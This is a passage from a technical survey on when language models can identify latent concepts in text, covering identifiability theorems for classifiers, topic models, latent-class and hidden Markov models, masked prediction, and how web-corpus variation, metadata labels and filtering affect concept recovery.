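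So the proof does not establish the general result, but its formula is reasonable for concepts that directly select the next word. The sentiment example suggests a different relationship for concepts that only slightly change the odds of many words. In that example, when the tokens are very similar, the log odds are nearly linear in the probability of positive sentiment, not in its logarithm. A linear classifier could separate positive from negative contexts under either relationship, so we cannot tell which one a model has learned from high accuracy, including on the 27 counterfactual pairs.

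### Recovery from classification

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, take another route. They study a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the same loss that language models minimize when they predict tokens. Their theorem makes four main assumptions about the data:

- Each class has a vector v of length one, and the differences between these vectors span the latent space.
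- For an example in class a, the latent vector z lies on the unit sphere and has a density proportional to exp(κ vₐ·z). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a round cloud centered on the class vector, and a larger κ makes it tighter.
- A continuous function turns each z into an observation x, and no two latent vectors give the same x.
- All classes are equally common.

At the lowest possible loss, the classifier's log odds equal the true ones. If w is a class's weight vector, and the classifier's scaling factor is included in w, then for any two classes a and b

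(wₐ − w_b)·f(x) = κ (vₐ − v_b)·z

The class vectors are spread out enough that these equations determine z as a linear function of f(x), so the embedding recovers the true latent vector up to a linear map.

The argument closely resembles the proof of agreement between two models, except that the process that generated the data replaces the second model. This works because the von Mises–Fisher assumption gives the true log odds the same dot-product form as the classifier's. If the true log odds had another form, a perfect classifier would still reproduce them, but its embedding need not be linear in z.

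In simulations with five latent dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the embedding explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the true latent vectors. With 20 dimensions, it explained 82.1 percent. With five dimensions, raising κ from 10 to 50 reduced recovery to 65.5 percent. These experiments used only 1,000 samples, so the decline in higher dimensions may partly reflect limited data. Recovery did not always depend on the exact distribution assumed. It was still 99.6 percent with a normal distribution, but fell to 85.4 percent with a Laplace distribution.

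Reizinger and colleagues also tested image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Linear readouts predicted most of the factors that human annotators had marked, such as differences in shape or texture, significantly better than chance. But the researchers point out that these factors are probably not the true latent variables, so the experiment supports the claim that factors can be read out linearly more than the claim that the classifiers recover the true latent variables.

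This theorem fits text in several ways. Next-token prediction is classification with tokens as classes, and 4,097 tokens could be enough to span 4,096 dimensions. A version of the theorem for weight vectors of length one has a stricter diversity condition. Random class vectors satisfy it if there are at least 2d of them, or 8,192 for the same width, which is still far below the size of Llama 3's vocabulary. Whether the true class vectors of tokens are spread out is unknown, because the unembeddings show only what a model has learned.

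The assumption of equal class frequencies does not hold for text, since "the" is far more common than "whom". Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover such imbalance. This seems the easiest assumption to relax, because unequal frequencies only add a constant to each log odds. A classifier with a bias term for each class could absorb these constants, and the embedding would then recover z up to a linear map and a shift.

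The latent distribution is harder to defend because it places all contexts that precede a given token in one round cluster. The word "bank" can follow talk of rivers or loans, and "the" can follow almost anything, so a single cluster describes the contexts of either word poorly.

Text cannot satisfy the assumption that the generator is continuous and maps different latent vectors to different observations. A sphere of two or more dimensions is connected and strings are discrete, so a continuous function from the sphere to strings would have to produce the same string everywhere. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by treating both concepts and text as discrete, but they lose the exact dot-product form that the cross-entropy proof depends on.

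## Conditions for discrete latent structure in text

The variability condition does not apply directly to discrete concepts such as tense, and the formula that Liu and colleagues derive for them is only approximate. Other discrete models have exact identifiability theorems, which require conditions on the zeros and ranks of probability tables.

### Anchor words in topic models

A topic model ignores word order. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each document has its own weights on the topics. In a document that is 70 percent sport and 30 percent cooking, each word comes from the sport topic with probability 0.7 and from the cooking topic with probability 0.3.

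The words alone may not determine the topics. For example, if every document is at least 10 percent sport, a different model could predict the same text by replacing the cooking topic with a blend of 90 percent cooking and 10 percent sport, then lowering each document's weight on sport to compensate.

The separability condition excludes this rival model. It requires every topic to have an anchor word, a word with positive probability in that topic and zero probability in all others. (*A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012) also sets a minimum for the positive probability.) In the rival model, every sport word also occurs in the blended topic, so sport has no anchor word.

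The table gives the word probabilities for three topics with a vocabulary of five words.

| Word | Sport | Cooking | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| goalkeeper | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| simmer | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| dividend | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| season | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| market | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the topics are equally common overall. For each word, a learner can record which other words tend to occur in the same documents. The record for "goalkeeper" is the pure sport pattern. The record for "season" is halfway between the sport and cooking patterns, and the record for "market" is a quarter sport, a quarter cooking and half finance. On a plot, the three anchor words are the corners of a triangle, and the other words lie on its edges or inside it. Once the learner has found the corners, the position of each other word shows how its occurrences are divided among the topics.

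Anchor words are not enough to identify the topics if the topic weights vary too little between documents. Suppose cooking makes up exactly a third of every document, while sport and finance share the rest in varying proportions. An anchor word for cooking then has the same expected frequency in every document. Any word that is equally common in sport and finance does too, so no algorithm can tell which of the two is the anchor. *Learning mixed membership models with a separable latent structure* (Ding, 2015) proves a general version of this result.

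### Are large topic models separable?

In *Most large topic models are approximately separable*, Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015) argue that separability follows from having few topics and a large vocabulary. Their theorem concerns approximate anchor words, which are at most λ times as probable in any other topic as in their own.

The theorem assumes that the topics are independent random draws from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a common prior for topic models. Its concentration parameter β₀ must be between 0 and 1, and a small value makes each topic favor a small part of the vocabulary. With K topics and W words, the probability that every topic has an approximate anchor word approaches one as W grows. If K grows too, it is enough for W / log W to exceed a constant multiple of

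K (K − 1 + 1/λ)^(β₀K)

Typical settings, with β₀ near 0.01 and 50 to 200 topics, keep the exponent between 0.5 and 2.

Ding also drew random topics from the prior, using the vocabulary sizes and topic counts of five benchmark datasets but not their text. With λ = 0.01, every topic had an approximate anchor word in 99.6 to 100 percent of the draws. This standard is loose when there are many topics. With 100 topics, the other 99 could together give an approximate anchor word 99 percent as much probability as its own topic does, so that topic might account for only about half of the word's uses. Ding's recovery theorem for a related model of rankings requires λ to be below 1/(8K²) for K components, or 1/80,000 when K is 100.

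Papers disagree about whether real topics are separable. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm* (2015) reports that the topics found by standard algorithms are approximately separable. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models - Going beyond SVD*, report colleagues' suggestion that real topics have many anchor words each. *Learning Topic Models: Identifiability and Finite-Sample Analysis* (2021) argues that topics are commonly correlated and share keywords, so they are not separable. The fitted topics are weak evidence of separability, because the algorithms often assume a Dirichlet prior with a small β₀, which itself favors topics with little overlap.

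### Three views of a hidden class

In a latent-class model, each text belongs to one hidden class, and several observed features, or views, are independent of one another within each class. These models do not require words that are exclusive to one class.

Suppose half of all texts are informal, and each sentence independently contains a contraction such as "don't" with probability 0.8 in informal texts and 0.2 in formal ones. The first two sentences then both contain a contraction in 34 percent of texts. Another model, with probabilities of 0.9 (informal) and 0.1 (formal) for the first sentence and 0.725 and 0.275 for the second, gives the same 34 percent and matches every other combination. Two views of each text, here its first two sentences, are therefore not enough to identify the classes.

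A third sentence rules out this rival. To match how often the first and third sentences both contain a contraction, the rival's contraction probabilities for the third sentence must also be 0.725 and 0.275. But then the second and third sentences would both contain a contraction in only 30 percent of texts, and the true figure is 34 percent.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, build on a general theorem by Kruskal. For each of three views, write the feature's distribution in each of the r classes as a row of a matrix. The matrix has Kruskal rank I if every set of I rows is linearly independent and I is the largest number for which this holds. The three views determine the model, up to the labels of the classes, if

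I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

In the example, all three ranks are 2 and r is 2, so both sides equal 6. If two views have the full rank r, the third needs only rank 2, which means no two classes have the same distribution in that view. The rank condition is the discrete counterpart of the variability condition because it requires the classes to differ in enough linearly independent ways.

Several tokens together can distinguish far more classes than one token can. Allman and colleagues show that if each view has κ possible values, 2⌈log r / log κ⌉ + 1 views are enough to identify r classes for almost all parameter values, where the brackets mean rounding up. With GPT-2's vocabulary, five conditionally independent tokens would be enough to identify the roughly one million configurations of twenty binary concepts, whereas the theorem about single next tokens would require a vocabulary of about a million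 tokens.

"Almost all" allows exceptions, and counting parameters does not always reveal them. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four binary features. It has 14 parameters and 15 freely varying probabilities, yet infinitely many parameter settings give the same distribution.

Text also fits the model poorly, because words such as "New" and "York" are not independent given a topic. The theorem assumes that the number of classes is known, and it identifies them only as an unstructured list, whose labels don't show which of the million classes share a feature such as the past tense.

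### Hidden Markov models and masked prediction

A hidden Markov model lets the class change from token to token. A transition matrix T gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states, and an emission matrix O gives the probability of each token in each state. The past, the current token and the future are independent given the current state, so they serve as three views. Allman and colleagues show that three consecutive tokens are enough to identify T and O for almost all parameter values if the vocabulary has at least as many tokens as there are states.

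Whether a prediction task gives a learner all three views depends on what it predicts. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked prediction tasks*, show that predicting one token from another does not identify the model. Their counterexample has three states and a symmetric T. A rival model uses OR as its emission matrix and RᵀTR as its transition matrix, where R is a rotation. Up to a constant, the table of predictions for neighboring tokens is

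(OR)(RᵀTR)(OR)ᵀ = OTOᵀ

so the rotation cancels. The axis of rotation is chosen so that all probabilities still sum to one, and a small enough angle keeps them between zero and one. The rotation also cancels for tokens two steps apart. Training on both distances in both directions therefore does not help.

Predicting two tokens jointly from a third is enough to identify the model, because the predictions form a three-way table to which Kruskal's theorem applies. Liu, Hsu and colleagues assume that the emission matrix O and the transition matrix T have full rank, that every token can occur, and that all states are equally common in the long run.

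An ordinary language model gets the three-way table from its usual task. It predicts each token from all earlier ones, and

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

If a hidden Markov model had produced the text, someone with a perfect next-token predictor could calculate the hidden Markov model's parameters in almost all cases. Even then, the predictor's own embeddings might not represent the hidden states.

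### Hierarchical selection models

Concepts also constrain how their parts fit together. In a selection model, a high-level concept is a function of lower-level variables, and the data contain only the combinations that the concept allows. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bicycle, which wheels, a frame and handlebars form only in certain arrangements. The paper's theorem for continuous visual concepts requires both sufficient variability and sparse links. If "Knight" and "Horse" always occur together, a model learns them as one concept.

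*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a discrete version for written reasoning. The latent variables select skills, such as substitution, and routing mechanisms that determine which earlier result to use next. Each latent variable must have a pure cue, an observed variable that is linked to no other latent variable and has more possible values than its latent variable has states. Unlike an anchor word, a value of the cue may occur in every state.

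Suppose a writer solving 2(x + 3) = 14 either divides first or expands first, and opens with one of three phrases. A table could record how often each phrase occurs with each continuation. If the phrase and the continuation are connected only through the choice of method, every row is a mixture of the same two distributions over continuations, one for each method. The table has three rows, but its nonnegative rank, the number of such distributions needed to build it, is at most two. This low rank suggests a hidden variable with two states.

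The proof compares such tables while holding the variable's other cues fixed. It uses rank and conditional-independence constraints to identify which observed variables share a latent variable. It then treats combinations of cues that lead to the same predictions as the same state. Repeating these steps from the bottom level upward recovers each latent variable up to the names of its states. The conditions also rule out accidental low ranks and pairs of latent variables with the same links.

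This theorem treats a text as a fixed list of variables with fixed links. In web text, the word that signals a choice might come third in one document and thirtieth in another, so a single position is unlikely to be a pure cue. Solutions written in a rigid format fit the theorem better, but they can vary too little. Kong, Liu and colleagues argue that showing one standard solution per problem leaves skills and routing entangled, because each skill almost always appears in its usual place. They suggest that reinforcement learning can add variation by generating alternative solutions and rewarding those that work.

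### Mode blindness in masked prediction

The identification theorems above assume exact knowledge of the relevant distributions. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) studies what a nearly perfect model trained to predict hidden tokens from visible ones can still get wrong.

Suppose a corpus is half code and half prose, and a model has learned both kinds of text perfectly but acts as if 75 percent of the corpus were code. When the visible tokens are clearly code, the overall proportion hardly affects what the hidden tokens should be, so the error barely raises the loss. Cai and Shi call this mode blindness, although the model can still tell code from prose and is wrong only about their proportions.

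By Bayes' rule, the model's odds of code are three times the correct odds in every context. With no visible tokens, its probability of code is 0.75 when it should be 0.5. If the correct odds are 999 to 1, the model's odds are 2,997 to 1, but its probability is only slightly too high, at 0.9997 instead of 0.9990.

The next table shows the average extra loss, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), for predicting all the hidden tokens together. The calculation assumes that the type can always be identified from the complete text and that the visible context is equally reliable for code and prose.

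| How often the visible context points to the right type | Extra loss from the wrong proportion |
|---|---|
| 50 percent (no information) | 0.144 nats |
| 90 percent | 0.057 nats |
| 99 percent | 0.0066 nats |
| 99.9 percent | 0.00067 nats |

The chain rule for Kullback–Leibler divergence explains the decline. It splits the model's total error, which is always 0.144 nats, into error about how often each visible context occurs and error about the hidden tokens given that context. The masked loss includes only the second part. If uncertainty about the type falls exponentially as more tokens become visible, so does the penalty for a wrong proportion.

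Short contexts restore the penalty because they leave the type uncertain. Cai and Shi tested this on simulated sequences of 63 tokens, with only the proportion left to learn. Its true value was 0.5, and the estimate started at 0.4. When every mask left 31 tokens visible, the estimate was still 0.400006 after 100,000 steps. When one mask in ten left a single token visible, the error halved in 776 steps.

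Hiding the whole text some of the time gives a stronger guarantee, because the loss then bounds the error in the full distribution over texts, whatever that distribution is. But this works only if the model predicts the hidden tokens jointly. If the loss scored each token separately when the whole text was hidden, the model would learn only how often each token occurs at each position.

In real text, the signal may fade more slowly than in the exponential theorem. Cai and Shi used simple classifiers to distinguish Python code from English web text, and German from English. Between 12 and 256 visible tokens, uncertainty fell roughly in inverse proportion to context length. It might fall faster with a better classifier.

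### What left-to-right prediction scores

A next-token predictor also predicts the early tokens, when the type of text is still uncertain. By the chain rule, its losses over a whole document add up to the loss on the complete distribution, so using the wrong proportion increases the total by the full 0.144 nats. If the first token indicates the right type 90 percent of the time, predicting that token accounts for 0.087 nats of the increase, and the later tokens account for the other 0.057.

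Exact next-token prediction therefore determines the proportion, but a low average loss may not. In a 1,000-token document, the error adds only 0.00014 nats per token. A model with an average excess loss of 0.001 nats per token could treat about 96 percent of the corpus as code when the correct share is half. Measuring the loss separately at each position would reveal such an error, because most of the added loss falls on the first few tokens.

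Training that leaves prompt tokens out of the loss, such as fine-tuning that scores only the answers, gives no direct information about how common each kind of prompt is.

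## How much independent variation web text contains

The variability condition requires an auxiliary variable, which in a web corpus could be a document's website, date, author, language, topic or format. The learner would have to be able to see this variable, and the concepts would have to be independent of each other at each of its values. Changing the variable would have to shift the concepts in different directions without changing how they are put into words.

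### What current corpora contain

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, documents a typical corpus. Of its 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1 percent come from web pages, 13.6 percent from academic PDFs and 6.9 percent from code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks contribute 0.04 percent. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 crawls. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language reduced these to 38.8 billion, all in English, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Two thirds of the 38.8 billion were exact copies of other documents.

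Other developers make different choices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of them from the web, and keeps near-copies that appear in both of its main web sources. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps only the web pages that a classifier confidently labels as English or Chinese. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus with a 4:5 ratio of Chinese to English and reports that a drop-down menu of month names occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

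*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) covers the languages that English corpora discard. It describes five billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of these combinations have at least 10,000 documents.

### Candidate environments

| Candidate | Does an ordinary language model see it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Rarely, because developers usually remove the address | Concepts remain related within a site |
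| Date | Rarely | Crawls record when a page was collected, not when someone wrote it |
| Author | Rarely | Authors differ in subject and style at once |
| Language | Yes, from the text | It changes how concepts become words |
| Topic or format | Only indirectly, from the text | Classifiers compute the labels from the text itself |

When a model does not see the source of a document, it has to infer it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the formula for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit:

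p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) p(source | context), with the sum running over both sources

The source is then a hidden class, and the conditions for latent-class models are more relevant than the variability condition.

Concepts can still be related when the model is given the source website. A newspaper's court reports are usually more formal and more negative than its travel pages, so formality and sentiment are related. Splitting the site by section or author would weaken this relationship but leave fewer documents in each group. Causal representation learning allows such relationships but generally needs more environments.

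Authors leave a detectable trace in their text. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell apart 13 *Guardian* writers. Classifiers using the later layers were 100 percent accurate. But 13 writers supply at most 12 independent contrasts, and the classifiers may have relied on the subjects each writer covers.

Language changes the mixing function. English speakers express formality partly by avoiding contractions, and Japanese speakers partly through verb endings. We could treat language as another latent variable, but the theorem requires every latent variable to vary within each setting, and language would be constant.

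Language is also confounded with genre. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of their 1,868 combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Comparing one of these languages with English therefore changes the subject and style as well as the language. Where the documents are translations of the same book, a thousand languages may add almost no variation in content.

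The corpus of *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese model, has a similar problem. It is 73 percent general web text, 24 percent legal documents and 3 percent encyclopedia articles, and its developers describe the three sources as disjoint in domain. The sources provide at most two contrasts, and moving from web to legal text changes topic, format and formality at once.

### A hundred websites and twelve directions

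Websites are the most numerous candidates. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents each in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, and 14.7 million smaller ones. Under the 2n + 1 count, the larger domains would be enough for more than 9,000 latent variables if each shifted the concepts in a new direction.

Suppose we describe each of 100 websites by how its concept distributions differ from those of the first site, which gives 99 difference vectors. Suppose also that 12 traits, such as the age of the readers and the strictness of the editing, determine these differences, and that the effects of the traits add up. Every difference vector is then a combination of the same 12 vectors, so the websites supply only 12 useful contrasts. By the 2n + 1 count, 12 contrasts are enough for six latent variables, whereas 99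 would be enough for 49. Another 10,000 websites that differ only in these traits would add no useful contrasts, but a site that differs in a new trait could add one.

Vectors estimated from samples of documents would almost certainly have rank 99 even if the true rank were 12, because random errors point in every direction. If a concept has a standard deviation of 1 within a site, its average over 1,000 documents has a standard error of about 0.03, so a direction in which the sites differ by less than that could easily be noise. Estimates for sites with fewer documents are even less precise.

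### How topic and format vary together

Wettig and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. The normalized mutual information between the two labels, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, was about 0.10. Since 24 categories have at most 4.6 bits of entropy, knowing a page's format removes at most about half a bit of uncertainty about its topic. Some pairs, such as documentation and software development, are strongly linked, but most occur about as often as they would if topic and format were independent.

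The web contains many pages that cover different topics in the same format, and many that cover the same topic in different formats. This variation makes it easier to separate topic from format. But the theorem requires other concepts, such as sentiment and formality, to be independent within each combination of topic and format, and this variation doesn't show that they are.

The 576 combinations may also supply far fewer than 575 independent shifts. If each topic shifts the concepts by a fixed amount, and each format adds its own fixed amount, the shifts span at most 23 + 23 = 46 directions. They can span more only if a format's effect depends on the topic. For example, tutorials might be friendlier than academic articles in cooking but not in law.

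Clustering is another way to find environments. Wettig and colleagues clustered pages by their embeddings from a separate text model and compared the 24 clusters with their own topic and format labels. The normalized mutual information was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format, and using 576 clusters hardly changed these figures. Clustering would therefore mostly find differences in topic and could miss differences in format.

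### The diversity coefficient

In *Beyond Scale*, Miranda, Lee and colleagues (2023) measure the variety of a dataset with the Task2Vec diversity coefficient. They take random batches of text and fine-tune the last layer of GPT-2 on each one. They then calculate how sensitive the model's log-probabilities are to each weight by averaging the square of the derivative. These sensitivities form a vector for the batch. The coefficient is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between pairs of these vectors.

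| Dataset | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| Almost entirely one repeated token | 0.053 |
| Patents | 0.158 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.168 |
| C4, a filtered web corpus | 0.237 |
| The Pile | 0.246 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 0.404 |

In artificial text with a known number of latent concepts, Miranda and colleagues found that the diversity coefficient rose with the number of concepts but eventually leveled off. They also pretrained models on patents, medical abstracts, or both. The mixture had the highest coefficient, 0.195, and models trained on it predicted general web text best. But the mixture also covered two subjects instead of one, so the experiment does not separate the effect of diversity from that of coverage.

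A high coefficient does not show that a dataset meets the variability condition. The dataset with the highest coefficient in the table consists of random tokens, which express no concepts.

Average distance is also a poor guide to rank. Suppose 50 of 100 batches share one vector and the other 50 share a second vector at right angles to the first. The average distance is about 0.5, but all the differences lie along one line, so their rank is one. If instead every pair of the 100 vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.9, the average distance is only 0.1, but the differences have rank 99.

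The batches are not environments either, because each is a random sample from the whole dataset. A batch contains documents from many websites, so much of the difference between websites averages out. The vectors also describe GPT-2's weights rather than the distributions of concepts, and nobody has shown how the two are related.

### Training models with source labels

Some developers give the model an auxiliary variable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training documents begin with their content type, language, domain and source.

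In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler label, the web domain. They put it before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Its predictions of held-out text did not improve.

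Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes. They concluded from this and other tests that the labels mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. An auxiliary variable plays the same role in nonlinear ICA. But the benchmark scores do not show whether the labels helped the model separate concepts.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found less favorable results in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, where they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Full web addresses improved the average score when the prompt included five worked examples, but made little difference without examples. Topic labels, format labels and a rough quality score did not help. Adding the quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below the 46.7 of an ordinary model. Fan and colleagues also could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-stage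 method, possibly because they used different data, models and evaluation software.

*Beyond URLs* continued these experiments with more detailed labels and tried placing the label after the text. The table shows the average scores on nine benchmarks.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
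| Quality score, fine-grained | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | 47.3 | 47.3 |

When labels were placed before the text, only the detailed ones helped. A detailed label could help by marking more independent directions of variation or by revealing what the document is about. Combining the web address with the fine-grained quality score gave no lasting benefit. The two labels may mark overlapping variation, or the model may have failed to use both, since Fan and colleagues observed that it did not use either one consistently.

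The label's position matters for the theory because predicting a label that comes after the text is a task like time-contrastive learning. When the label comes before the text, the network receives it as input, so training does less to make the network infer it from the words.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this problem in artificial languages with known latent variables. They built each grammar by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gives 32 possible grammars. They trained some models with labels for one, three or all five choices in about half of the training sentences, and others with no labels.

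The researchers then removed the labels and trained linear classifiers to predict the choices from the models' activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did about as well as chance for models trained with three or five labels, and clearly better for models trained without labels. The next table shows how often the models completed a sentence grammatically.

| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
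|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Without labels at test time, all these models had about the same average prediction loss. So models with similar loss can differ greatly in how well they represent the latent variables in short contexts. The experiment also shows that supplying a true auxiliary variable can make the latent variables harder to recover, at least when the label comes first.

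Researchers have tested few other candidates. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from geographic labels on news articles, and proposes similar tests for publication date and source type. *KoCo* (2026) reports a further gain from a different type of label on documents from the corpus Gao and colleagues used. Since the text was the same, the size of these gains depends on the label and cannot measure how much the text varies.

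### Emotion labels as an auxiliary variable

*Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* applies nonlinear ICA to text more directly, with language embeddings as the observed data and emotion labels as the auxiliary variable. It uses CEBRA, a contrastive learning method that guarantees linear identifiability under its assumptions. In preliminary experiments, the learned space separated the emotions linearly, and training runs with different random starting points learned spaces that matched up to a linear map.

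The separation is unsurprising because the training used the emotion labels. The agreement between runs is better evidence of identifiability, but the paper does not establish what the learned variables represent.

The number of labels also limits what the method could recover. Six emotions, for example, would supply at most five independent contrasts, enough for two latent variables under the 2n + 1 count. There could be fewer independent contrasts in practice. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that language models represent emotions in a low-dimensional space, so labels such as anger and annoyance may shift nearly the same variables. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the models' activations, not the concepts in the text.

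### What filtering does to the variation

Changing how much text comes from each source does not change the rank. If a developer doubles the share of science pages but picks them at random, the concept distribution within science stays the same. The learner gets more data from science and less from the other sources. But removing a source entirely can lower the rank, and an English-only filter removes language as an environment.

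Selecting documents within a source has a subtler effect. Suppose the probability of keeping a document x is w(x), whichever source u it comes from. Then

log p(x | u, kept) = log p(x | u) + log w(x) − log Z(u)

where Z(u) is the share of documents kept from that source. The term log w(x) cancels when we compare two sources, so the differences between them survive, apart from a constant.

Quality filters can make independent concepts dependent. Suppose half the documents on a site are formal and half are technical, independently of each other, and a filter removes those that are neither. The three remaining combinations are equally common, so two thirds of the remaining documents are formal and two thirds are technical. Only one third are both, compared with the four ninths expected under independence. The filter has created a correlation of −0.5 between the two concepts. Sorting pages by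 a topic label computed from their text can create dependence in the same way.

A filter that differs between sources can also add variation. Olmo 3 ranked web pages by quality within each of 24 topics and set separate rates for repeating or discarding pages for each topic. These rates do not cancel when we compare topics, so the selection may shift the concepts in directions that no writer intended.

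Quality filters change the proportions of topics and formats in a corpus, and they also select particular pages within each combination of topic and format. Wettig and colleagues reproduced the proportions that two filters create, but chose pages at random within each combination. This achieved 84 percent of the average benchmark gain from the filter used for FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, but only 35 percent of the gain from the other filter. The second filter's gain therefore seems to depend more on which pages it selects within each combination.

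### Duplicates, translations and synthetic text

Copies add no new contrasts, although repetition can affect which facts a model learns. Copies can also reduce the differences between environments. For example, a press release on 50 websites makes those sites more alike. Removing the extra copies makes the sites more distinct, but the surviving copy keeps only one address and one date. The developers of Olmo 3 kept the version with the latest crawl date.

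Deduplication can also remove useful comparisons. One deduplication procedure for academic PDFs looked for pairs of documents that were at least 75 percent similar. Two documents that differed only in tense or in the name of a country could meet that threshold, and one of them would be removed.

Machine translation can separate language from genre by adding, for example, tutorials in a language that previously had only religious texts. But a faithful translation keeps the sentiment and topic of the original, so it adds little variation in those concepts. The corpus of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model, contains 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in the Latin alphabet, but people wrote only about 0.02 billion of them. The rest are machine translations and conversations written by another model. A learner that compared this text with ordinary Tamil might pick up patterns from the translation system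 as well as from the language.

A developer could fill gaps more deliberately with model-written text, for example by requesting informal legal advice or cheerful technical manuals, which are rare on the web. If the prompts varied formality and technicality separately, the resulting text would weaken the correlation between the two. But the prompts would not vary concepts that nobody thought to include, and the model's own style might appear in all the results.

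### Quantities nobody has measured

No published study has estimated the rank of the concept shifts across the websites, dates or authors in a pretraining corpus. It is also unknown how large the weaker shifts are, how closely concepts are related within a website, and whether websites put the same concepts into words in the same way. Studies of filtering and deduplication report benchmark scores, which do not measure these properties. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that it is unclear whether larger datasets help because of their size or because they cover more diverse environments.

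A partial estimate seems feasible. Researchers could use classifiers to score 50 named concepts in documents from 1,000 websites, compute each site's averages, and count the singular values that are larger than sampling noise would produce. Shifts in averages are not enough to separate Gaussian latent variables, so researchers would also need to compare the spread of each concept and the relationships between concepts across sites. The classifiers' errors could also differ between websites and look like real shifts. Even a careful study would cover only the listed concepts, while the theorems require enough variation for every latent variable that helped generate the text.

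## How frequency and rewording change what a model represents

Identifiability proofs assume the exact data distribution, but training uses a finite sample. A corpus could therefore vary in every direction the theorems require and still contain too few examples of variation in some of those directions. Suppose a fact appears ten times in two trillion tokens. A model that hadn't learned it and assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11 nats each time, which adds about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token to the average loss. Two models could therefore make completely different predictions about this fact and have practically the same average loss.

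A sample also leaves most contexts untested, but the theorem about next-token predictors requires equal predictions in all of them. Factual knowledge is useful for studying both gaps because researchers can count how often a fact occurs and control its wording.

### Linear maps for factual relations

A factual relation links subjects to objects, as "capital of" links France to Paris. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the frequency of such pairs in pretraining data predicts how simply a model represents the relation. The study used OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, both trained on the Dolma corpus, and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, trained on the Pile. It covered 25 relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects.

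Their measure is the linear relational embedding, or LRE. Let s be the model's internal vector for the subject in a middle layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the object. The layers in between are nonlinear, but their derivatives at any one subject give a linear approximation. Averaging over eight subjects produces a single matrix W and a single vector b for the whole relation:

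o ≈ βWs + b

where β is a scaling factor. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which this formula gives the same next token as the model. Causality measures whether W also works in reverse. For example, the researchers use it to edit the vector for Miles Davis, and check whether the model now answers that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality, because a poorly trained model that gives the same answer for every subject can have high faithfulness.

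For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, at checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. A relation's causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. The table shows the average count above which causality was consistently high, with a mean over 0.9.

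| Model | Corpus | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | The Pile | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | about 4,000 |

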